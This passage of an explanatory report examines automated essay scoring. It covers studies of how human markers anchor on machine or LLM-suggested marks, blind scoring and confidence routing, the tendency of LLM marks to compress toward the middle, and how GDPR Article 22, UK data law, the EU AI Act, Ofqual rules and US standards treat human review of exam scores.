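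For text-entry questions, the agency's content experts review every unique answer and decide whether to give credit to those that don't fit the original rules. An agency spokesperson gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". The correction raised scores on about 1.7 per cent of more than 1.6 million exams and improved the ratings of nine schools and five districts. No district had to request it or pay a fee, and no pupil lost points.

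Essays can't go through quite the same process, because hardly any two are alike and a decision about one doesn't automatically apply to another. The agency would have to group essays by a shared feature, such as the condition code that resulted in a zero, and have people read a sample from each group.

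## What happens when a reviewer sees the machine's score

A reviewer who knows that an engine scored an essay zero will probably read it differently from one who doesn't. Psychologists describe two ways this can go wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to judge too close to a number already seen. A scorer who would have given an essay 4 might settle on 3 after seeing the engine's 2, even while trying to judge it afresh. Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act names as a risk, means accepting a machine's output without checking it properly. A scorer in a hurry might skim the essay, find nothing that obviously contradicts the 2, and confirm it.

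Blind scoring keeps the scorer from moving towards the machine's score or trying to confirm it, because the scorer hasn't seen it. It also protects any rule that compares the two scores. Suppose an essay deserves 4, the engine gives it 2, and essays go to another reader when the scores differ by more than one point. A blind scorer gives it 4, so another reader sees it. A scorer who has seen the 2 and moves halfway towards it gives the essay 3. The gap is then only one point, so nobody else reads the essay, and a programme that averages the two scores reports 2.5.

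A programme that wants to use both scores can average them after the scorer has finished, so it knows exactly how much weight the engine's score received. If scorers do the averaging in their heads, that weight is unknown, and high agreement with the engine may only mean that they copied it.

### A wrong mark with two labels

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. The exercise had five parts, and a checklist showed which were correct. Some teachers saw a version with four correct parts, for which the fair mark was 8, and the rest saw a version with only one, for which it was 2.

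| Fair mark | Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. On average, the teachers removed about half the error when the mark was too harsh and less than half when it was too generous. These averages don't show how many teachers left the 5 unchanged.

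The researchers emphasise that the distance was 22 per cent larger when a harsh mark carried the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The plain averages differ by about 14 per cent. The label made no reliable difference on generous marks.

The effect of the label is small compared with the distance that remained under either label. The study can't show how much of that distance is due to anchoring, because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion. Some teachers may have thought that a pupil with one correct answer deserved more than 2. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (AEA RCT Registry) and *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) each describe a later trial that includes teachers who get no AI suggestion, which should help to separate these explanations.

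The paper's explanation of why teachers deferred to the harsh AI mark is weaker than its evidence that they did. It attributes the deference to their belief in the AI's ability, but it also reports that they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's. The teachers also answered those questions after marking, so their answers may partly be attempts to justify the marks they had just given.

An essay has no checklist, so a scorer might rely more on the suggested score. Or reading several hundred words might give the scorer a firmer opinion. The Greek experiment can't settle this, because each teacher marked only one short exercise.

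### Committing to a grade first

A machine's score sways people less once they have written down their own grade. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports an experiment at a Ghanaian organisation that sends graduates to teach in rural schools. Each of 697 applicants wrote six short essays, which staff and former fellows graded from 1 to 5. For nearly half of the applications, the graders entered a grade, then saw one from GPT-4 and could change their own.

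Graders gave the same grade as GPT-4 on 36 per cent of essays before they saw its grade and on about 48 per cent afterwards. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, they changed it 28.5 per cent of the time, often closing only part of the gap, and their final grade still differed from GPT-4's 80.6 per cent of the time.

The reviewers in Ghana were much more willing to lower their grades than to raise them. They revised 62 per cent of the grades that were higher than GPT-4's but only 23 per cent of those that were lower. This resembles the Greek result, in which only harsh AI marks had extra influence. The reviewers in Ghana may have had a good reason, though, because GPT-4 usually gave higher grades than they did, which made a low grade from it a stronger signal.

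Counting how often graders overruled a wrong grade would require knowing the right one, but two people grading separately agreed on only 44 per cent of the essays. Applicants who scored at least 18 points in total could attend a day of interviews and exercises, where different assessors judged them without knowing their essay grades. Those judgements are a better check on the grades than a third opinion on the essays would be. The figures below adjust for differences between the groups.

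| Who decided the essay grades | Invited | Received an offer | Accepted an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| People shown GPT-4's grade | 65% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4 alone | 89% | 38% | 26% |

The gains from assistance were too small to distinguish from chance, and assisted grading took 13 to 17 per cent longer. Agreement with the engine rose by about 12 percentage points, which an agency that treats agreement as accuracy would have recorded as an improvement, although there was no clear improvement in who was hired.

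The bottom row supports the view that people are the weaker part, but less strongly than it seems to. GPT-4 gave higher grades and so invited many more applicants. Among the 30 top-ranked applicants in each group, GPT-4's choices still received more offers than those of people working alone. But the difference between GPT-4 and the assisted graders among the top 30 was too uncertain to show that overruling GPT-4 had made the ranking worse.

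Graders who knew that a GPT-4 grade would follow also spent about 10 per cent less time before entering their own. Blind scoring can't prevent this if scorers know that an engine has also read the essay. Graders came to trust GPT-4 less as they went on, apparently because it didn't mark down essays that applicants had written with a language model, though the rubric didn't tell graders to penalise them either. A scorer who reads essays for eight weeks may therefore behave quite differently from someone in a ten-minute survey.

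### Where assistance helped

The clearest benefit so far is in feedback. The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* describes a randomised trial with 354 students, in which teaching assistants saw an AI tool's comments on essays and decided what to keep. Students who received this feedback revised their essays better than those whose feedback came from people alone, by about as much as moving from the 50th percentile to the 70th.

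The assistants agreed with 88 per cent of the tool's judgements against the rubric and corrected 12 per cent. The university takes the corrections as evidence that human oversight matters. They show that the assistants didn't accept everything, but the 88 per cent could include mistakes they missed. To find out, other assistants would have to judge the same essays without seeing the tool's answers. Differences between markers also matter less for feedback than for scoring, because a comment can help a student even if another marker would have written a different one.

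Xiao and Ma (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, study a task closer to a test scorer's work. They report that their system improved the performance and efficiency of both novice and expert graders, particularly on essays where the model had low confidence. Texas and Florida send such essays to human scorers with the engine's score hidden. If the result held for state tests, hiding the score would make those scorers perform worse and less efficiently than if they could see it.

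In Texas, readers who hadn't seen the engine's scores corrected its harshness on conventions in low-confidence English I essays. If they had seen those scores, they might well have marked somewhat too harshly themselves. A programme could try the Ghanaian order, in which the scorer enters a score before seeing the engine's. If it kept the scorer's scores from before and after, it could measure the effect of seeing the engine's score and still have a blind score for checking the engine.

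Instructors often like working with these tools. *CoGrader* (2025) reports very positive impressions from instructors who graded project reports with a language model's help, but satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. In radiology, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what the radiologists already knew. The researchers recommend giving each case to either a person or the AI, and only rarely to a person assisted by the AI. Confidence-based routing with blind scorers roughly follows this recommendation.

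### Marks drawn towards the middle

A university lecturer who pastes an essay into a chatbot has none of these safeguards. The lecturer sees the suggested mark at once, and nobody has fitted the model to the department's own marking. *AI in University Assessment*, from the Cambridge-led research project OpRaise, used 761 psychology essays to test how good such marks are. The essays came from 125 student volunteers, and three universities had marked them for the students' degrees between 2022 and 2025.

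The researchers used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark the essays. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the essays and chose the best one for each model. The results below combine the three models' marks. A band is a degree class: First (70 and above), upper second (60 to 69), lower second (50 to 59), Third (40 to 49) or fail.

| University | Same band as the human mark | Average difference, out of 100 | QWK |
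|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

According to the project's research paper, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), 53 per cent of the Cambridge test essays and 36 per cent of the Manchester Metropolitan ones had human marks in the 60s. A lecturer who gave every essay 65 without reading it would have matched the human band that often. At Manchester Metropolitan, the models did no better than that. The models had some ability to tell better essays from worse ones, as the QWK values show, but not enough to place them in the right band more often.

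All three models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave First-class essays about 12 marks too few and essays below 50 about 12 too many, but were less than two marks off on essays with a human mark of 60 to 64. A ten-mark difference between two essays shrank to about three. Telling the models to resist this tendency didn't improve any of them.

Even a perfect marker would produce part of the shrinkage, because the highest human marks include some that were too generous and the lowest include some that were too harsh. The effect is larger when lecturers agree less. Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which two markers' scores correlated at between 0.47 and 0.93. Even at 0.47, a perfect marker would reduce a ten-mark difference to almost five, so the models compress marks well beyond what human error can explain.

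OpRaise concludes that AI is least accurate at the boundaries that matter most, between a First and an upper second and between a pass and a fail. That's right for those two boundaries, but the models did best near 60, the line between a lower and an upper second.

Asking a second model offers little protection. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of the essays, against 19 per cent if their errors had been independent. They also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with lecturers least. OpRaise warns that its figures apply only to these models, and they are weaker evidence about engines fitted to a particular test. (The Texas engine did show a similar pull on doubtful essays, however.)

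### A lecturer who keeps the final say

OpRaise's advisory board wants people to keep final authority over marks. How much that protects a student depends on what the lecturer does after seeing the machine's mark. The table uses the study's averages to estimate the machine's mark for each human mark. The final column assumes that the lecturer moves a third of the way towards the machine's mark, which is an invented figure.

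| Lecturer's own mark | Typical machine mark | Final mark | Change of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 63 | 69 | First to upper second |
| 65 | 61 | 64 | None |
| 48 | 57 | 51 | Third to lower second |
| 38 | 54 | 43 | Fail to Third |

The lecturer has made every decision, and none of the final marks would look odd to a colleague. Some of the changes might correct a mark that was too generous or too harsh. But the lecturer can't tell which ones do, because a model that gives nearly every essay a middling mark would have suggested about 63 whether or not the original mark was right.

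OpRaise says that work pressure may lead markers to defer to AI inappropriately, but it didn't test this and lists it as a question for further research. In an announcement, the University of Cambridge (2026) describes a safer use of AI as a "second pair of eyes", where a large gap between the lecturer's mark and the AI's leads to another human reading. This would work best if lecturers recorded their marks before seeing the AI's.

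If a gap of ten marks between the lecturer and the machine triggered a query, then by the same averages any lecturer's mark above about 74 or below about 46 would typically be questioned, even when it was right. The best students would have their marks questioned most often. Comparing each gap with the usual gap for essays at that level would avoid this.

A smaller study shows why lecturers can't correct machine marks just by adding a few back. In the study, which Times Higher Education reported on in 2026, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, with four kinds of instructions. Again, weak essays got higher marks than people had given them, and strong essays got lower ones. But ChatGPT's average was higher than the human average in all but one case, whereas the OpRaise models marked lower on average. For one essay, the two marks were 40 apart.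 ChatGPT's overall marks also matched the human marks more closely than its marks for individual criteria did, so a plausible total could hide several errors that cancelled out.

Warnings may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment on a different task, in which 93 per cent of participants warned of possible errors said they noticed some, compared with about 82 per cent of the others.

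### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many policies assume that a person can catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a public-policy scholar at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they do harm. People generally can't do what the policies ask, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and have trouble telling the two apart. Yet requiring human oversight makes the system look safe. An agency can then adopt an algorithm it couldn't have defended without that oversight, and the employee who approved the result takes the blame when the algorithm fails.

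Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. One of the researchers behind the Greek experiment similarly told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

The experiments support the first part of his argument. Greek teachers corrected only roughly half of an error when they had a checklist with the answer, and Ghanaian graders rejected most of the advice from a system whose grades predicted interview results better than their own. Massachusetts is a fair example of the second part. When asked about an error, the state cited its human reading of 10 per cent of essays, which hadn't revealed the error.

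One reply is that imperfect oversight is better than none. The Greek teachers who saw a harsh AI mark still gave back nearly half of the three missing points, all of which the pupil would have lost without a reviewer. Green would presumably answer that this comparison leaves out the decision to adopt the system. If reviewers halve the damage from each error, but their presence persuades an agency to accept an engine that makes three times as many errors, pupils end up worse off.

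A better reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who see an algorithm's output and have to judge it. A blind scorer marks the essay as they would have without an engine, and the programme compares the results, so the scorer doesn't have to notice that the engine is wrong. The readers who gave the higher conventions scores in Texas didn't know they were correcting anything.

This reply works for the essays that people read, but not for the rest. For those, pupils depend on the agency to examine the comparisons and act on them, which is close to the institutional duty that Green wants. The reply also does little for the lecturer with a chatbot's mark on the screen, whose position is the one Green criticises.

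### Which tests keep their scorers blind

Texas and Florida both hide the machine's score from their human scorers. The GRE and ACT rules about gaps between human and machine scores make little sense unless their scorers can't see it either, though a clear public promise would be better than an inference.

It is unclear what TOEFL scorers see when the engine passes them an answer or a candidate disputes a score. The same is true of Linguaskill's examiners and the experts who read low-confidence essays in Massachusetts. What reviewers see could matter a great deal on PTE Academic, because a reviewer who sees that the software has given a memorised template full marks for content may be slower to give it zero.

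Appeals are the hardest case because a reader who knows an essay is under appeal knows that somebody thought its score was too low, even if the score is hidden. A programme could address this by mixing appealed essays into the ordinary scoring queue, as Data Recognition Corporation already does with its check papers.

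## What law and exam regulators require of human review

Suppose a 17-year-old fails a school-leaving exam by one point after an engine scores her essay 3 out of 6. Nobody has read the essay, because the engine reported high confidence in the score and the essay wasn't in the random sample chosen for human review. England's exam regulator would not allow this. In the EU, its legality depends on whether a law authorises the arrangement and on how the pupil can challenge the result. In the United States, the decision is mostly up to the state that runs the test.

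None of the main rules in these places sets a minimum share of essays that people must read. The agencies themselves chose the quarter that Texas promised and the tenth that Massachusetts reports.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers exam answers. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in 2017, under the previous law, when it ruled that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had brought the case because he wanted to see a paper he had failed.

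Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The court treats this as a prohibition, so a pupil would not have to object for it to apply.

Her result seems to qualify. *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), from the EU's data protection authorities, gives university admission as an example of a significant effect, and failing a school-leaving exam can rule out university. Software alone produced her essay score, and if the rest of the exam was multiple choice, a machine probably marked that too.

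The authorities also warn organisations against faking human involvement to escape the rule. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of drivers it had accused of fraud was little more than symbolic. An official's approval of 50,000 exam results with one click would probably not count as meaningful review either.

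An organisation can make solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. A state exam would normally need such a law. Consent means little from a pupil who can't refuse the exam. A company that runs a private language test could argue that its contract with the candidate makes automated scoring necessary, but that is difficult if it used to have a person score every answer.

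A GDPR recital, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, also states that solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern children. The authorities don't read this as an absolute ban, but they advise organisations generally not to rely on the exceptions to justify such decisions about children.

If the exception relied on is a contract or consent, the candidate can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 may therefore require a person to read the essay only if the candidate asks after the result comes out. The organisation must normally provide this review free of charge. If Article 22 covers a TOEFL writing score that came from the engine alone, ETS's review fee and its refusal to review scores that candidates have already had sent out look hard to defend for candidates in the EU.

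### When a score is already the decision

A testing company might argue that it only supplies a score and that a university makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made a similar argument after a bank refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. It said it sent information to its partners, who made the decisions.

The Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. The agency would escape Article 22 because it didn't decide on the loan, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it hadn't calculated it.

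The same reasoning could apply to essay scores. If a university automatically rejects anyone with a writing score below 24, the score in effect determines the outcome. An admissions officer who reads the whole file and treats a 23 as one weakness among several draws on it much less. "Strongly" has no numerical threshold, and the court has not applied the ruling to an exam.

For the school-leaving exam, the ruling mainly makes it harder to rely on a formal sign-off. A company such as Cambium usually processes pupils' answers on an agency's behalf, so the agency is responsible for the decision anyway. If the agency adopts every unreviewed engine score unchanged, it can hardly claim that its own staff decided those scores.

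### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK kept nearly the same Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They are also more permissive. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy.

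A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement, so they could decide whether checking a sample of essays is enough.

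The best current guide is the ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which opened for consultation on 31 March and will inform a statutory code of practice. The law firm Wiggin says the ICO proposes a broad meaning of "decision" that covers a "conclusion or outcome". An exam mark easily fits that definition. According to a legal commentary published by Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On that view, an appeal comes too late to count as involvement in the original decision.

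An appeal can still satisfy the safeguards, which require the organisation to give people information about automated decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Data protection law would probably allow a UK exam board to let the engine alone mark the pupil's essay if the board did all this and had a lawful basis for the processing.

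The Act keeps strict limits on automated decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or religion. A pupil who writes about her illness or her faith puts such information in her essay. A scoring engine that uses a language model processes those words along with the rest, although an exam board could argue that it scores the writing and not the disclosure.

The ICO's draft impact assessment, ICO (2026), cites evidence of "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". A separate ICO report on more than 30 employers, as summarised by the law firm A&O Shearman, found that they often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective oversight. Hiring differs from examining, but large employers and exam boards both handle many similar cases and have a strong reason to keep human checks short.

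### Whether reading other candidates' essays counts

The agency that failed the pupil may have paid for thousands of human readings. None of them was a reading of her essay before she got her result:

| What people did | Before her result? | Read her essay? | Power over her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored the essays used to fit the engine | Yes | No | Indirect |
| Read low-confidence essays | Yes | No | None |
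| Read a random sample | Usually | No | Only if it exposes a fault and the agency rescores |
| Approved the results as a batch | Yes | No | In theory |
| Read her essay on appeal | No | Yes | Direct |

The best argument for counting the sample as human review is that people made a real decision about the batch. Suppose the agency withholds every score on a question until the sample is complete, and a supervisor can send the whole question to human scorers. If the supervisor releases the scores instead, someone with authority has considered the evidence and judged the engine good enough.

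But that person decided whether to trust the engine, not whether her essay deserved a 3. The false zero in Lowell shows how different those two questions are. The UK test refers to involvement in "the taking of the decision", which most naturally means the decision about her. The law firm Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* advises organisations to check whether their processes are "effectively automated end to end", as the process that scored her essay was.

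A similar argument arose in England in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams and a statistical model helped to set A-level grades. The Information Commissioner's Office reported at the time that the exam regulator had said no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board officers were involved. The government dropped the model's grades within days, so no court ruled on the claim. The regulator had a stronger case than an agency would have for an essay that no person had read, because teachers had at least ranked every pupil.

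If checking a random sample doesn't count as human review of the other essays, two candidates in the same exam can have different legal positions because they were treated differently. A pupil whose essay was in the sample had a human decision, while her neighbour, whose essay was not, had an automated one.

### The overseers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems more than the individual decisions made with them. It classifies systems meant for evaluating learning outcomes or for admissions as high-risk. This includes an essay-scoring engine whose score causes a pupil to fail.

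The EU AI Act might not treat a scoring engine as high-risk if it only checks human scores. The Act exempts some systems that look for departures from an earlier pattern of human decisions without replacing those decisions, and one of its recitals gives the example of software that checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies. Check scoring on the GRE is somewhat similar, because the human scores alone determine the result. However, the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, and it is debatable whether scoring an essay is profiling.

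Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk scoring engine to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement is modest, given how far markers in the Greek and Ghanaian experiments moved towards a suggested mark. Blind scoring would protect markers better, but the Article does not require it.

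Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organisation that uses the engine must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the engine, keep its logs and tell candidates that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Under Article 86, a candidate could ask for an explanation of the engine's role in her result.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a person to read every essay. It normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification software before police or other users act on it, but it has no similar requirement for exam scores. Reading a sample of essays can therefore count as part of the oversight, provided the people who study the results can act on them.

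The counter-argument is that overseers must be able to disregard the engine's output "in any particular situation", which they can't do for an essay they never see. This rule could be read as requiring better ways to find suspicious scores, such as comparing a zero with the pupil's other answers. It is harder to read the rule as requiring a person to review every essay.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply to exam-scoring engines from 2 December 2027. The GDPR will protect a pupil who sits the exam in summer 2027, but Articles 14 and 26 will not yet apply.

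### Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker

Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, told exam boards and other awarding organisations in September 2023 that they could not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking decisions. According to *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, the rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

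The other reasons were precautionary. Ofqual thought bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. *Using AI in marking* (2026), by two Ofqual staff, adds that candidates might find an AI mark hard to challenge if nobody can reliably explain it.

The point about challenges is weaker than it seems, because human scorers seldom explain their marks in detail either, and a second person can mark the essay afresh without knowing why the first score was low. Transparency also depends on the engine. Williamson (2026) notes in the Ofqual working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* that experts can fully interpret an older engine with hand-picked features but not one built on a large language model. The ban covers both kinds of engine if they count as AI, but it doesn't cover software that simply compares answers with a list set by people.

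Having a machine mark an essay that no person reads would break Ofqual's rule, even if people read other students' essays, because the rule concerns how each student's mark is decided. It is less clear what else the rule excludes. Ofqual usually describes the prohibited use as AI acting as the "sole" marker, but Williamson writes at one point that using it as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. If "primary" is part of the rule, an exam board might not be able to use the engine's score as the main mark, even if a person glanced at every essay.

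Williamson is open to a different rule. She suggests that if AI were the primary marker, people could mark all the answers again, mark a subset, or only monitor the statistics. She calls the amount of human involvement needed for accountability "a key regulatory question", and admits that it would be difficult to add human review without losing the savings. She concludes that the evidence doesn't support AI marking in general, but that a case could be made for particular qualifications.

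Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 but didn't lift the ban. The new version sets out how Ofqual will enable "safe AI driven innovation" and keep its rules proportionate. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from an association of teachers of deaf children, repeats Ofqual's assurance that its "regulatory approach remains the same". That month, Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said he expected AI to have an important place in the system but argued that "we must remain in charge", according to Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*. He had told MPs in January that AI was not ready to mark GCSEs and A levels, as Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports.

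### Pressure to allow more

In a survey described in FE News' *Digital Assessment*, over 60 per cent of awarding organisations called AI-assisted marking a priority, and 79 per cent thought clear regulatory guidance would help them innovate.

The industry argues that human marking was never perfect, so the fair question is whether AI improves the whole process. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI matched moderated benchmark marks on more than 91 per cent of tens of thousands of answers and sent low-confidence answers to people. Williamson asks for this kind of evidence, but the association doesn't identify the test or the type of answer, and a 91 per cent match would be remarkable on essays marked on a long scale but ordinary on one-word answers.

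There is little public evidence from trials by England's exam boards. *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment*, by the marking software supplier RM, mentions trial work with existing customers but does not name them. It adds that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements appear to allow.

Jisc, which provides digital services to British colleges and universities, ran year-long pilots at 38 institutions. FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach* reports that participants found it hard to keep a human in the loop and identified parallel marking as one remedy. Parallel marking is close to blind scoring if the lecturer marks without seeing the AI's result.

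A ban on marking by AI alone can guarantee little, as the rules for coursework show. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the largest exam boards, lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework, provided that AI is never the "sole or primary" means. Will Van Reyk of St Paul's School in London objected that teachers had no training for this and that there was no evidence that general chatbots mark fairly, according to *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* on the news aggregator Head Topics.

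His objection is strong. A teacher who reads a chatbot's mark, skims the work and agrees has technically complied with the rule, but the candidate may get little more independent judgement than a pupil whose essay nobody read.

### A fine for automated marking without AI

Ofqual can punish poor monitoring even where it allows a machine to mark alone. In 2026 it fined Cambridge English £875,000 for errors in the listening and reading parts of IELTS, which universities and immigration authorities accept as proof of English. The software compared candidates' typed answers with lists set by subject experts, without machine learning, so the ban on AI as sole marker didn't apply.

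According to Ofqual, the system marked 93,865 responses wrongly between August 2023 and September 2025, about one for every 82 tests taken. This gave 62,794 people a wrong result for listening or reading, and 21,717 of them later got a different overall score. The overall score went down in 1,115 cases. Cambridge English did not find the fault for two years, until it updated its error-monitoring system.

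The fine comes to about £14 for each person with a wrong result, but the company also spent over £6 million on putting things right. A rule about who marks would not have caught the IELTS fault. Ofqual had grounds to act on it because the company had a duty to monitor the marking. That duty is a useful second protection for essays that no human reads.

### Standards and state law in the United States

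No general federal law gives American pupils the right to have a person read their essays. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on school testing, requires state tests to be consistent with nationally recognised professional standards. The usual reference for these standards is *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education.

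Under those standards, a testing programme that scores complex answers by computer should document the basis for the algorithm and its accuracy, monitor the quality of scoring, and document and correct any systematic source of error. A state could do all this without anyone reading the pupil's essay. The duty to correct errors would help her most if other pupils' appeals showed that the engine had misjudged essays like hers, as the third-grade appeals in Texas may have done in 2025.

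State agencies and their contracts otherwise determine the details. An agency can set the share of essays that humans must review or a threshold for agreement between human and machine scores, but it can usually change these requirements without new legislation. For example, the Texas agency presented its ideas for rerouting essays in a technical report.

California has one of the clearest American definitions of human involvement. Under privacy regulations that businesses must follow from January 2027, a reviewer has to know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The rules cover significant decisions about educational credentials such as diplomas and certificates. Someone who read only other candidates' essays would not meet this definition, because they would not have analysed the output for the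 candidate being decided on. But the rules apply to larger commercial businesses, so they would not cover a state school test or, generally, a non-profit such as ETS.

The exception is Texas, where a person would read this pupil's essay before her score became final. House Bill 8, which replaces STAAR with three shorter tests a year from 2027–28, also requires automatic rescoring for pupils one point short. A classmate who was two points short, with an essay scored just as badly, would get a rescore only if the district asked for one.
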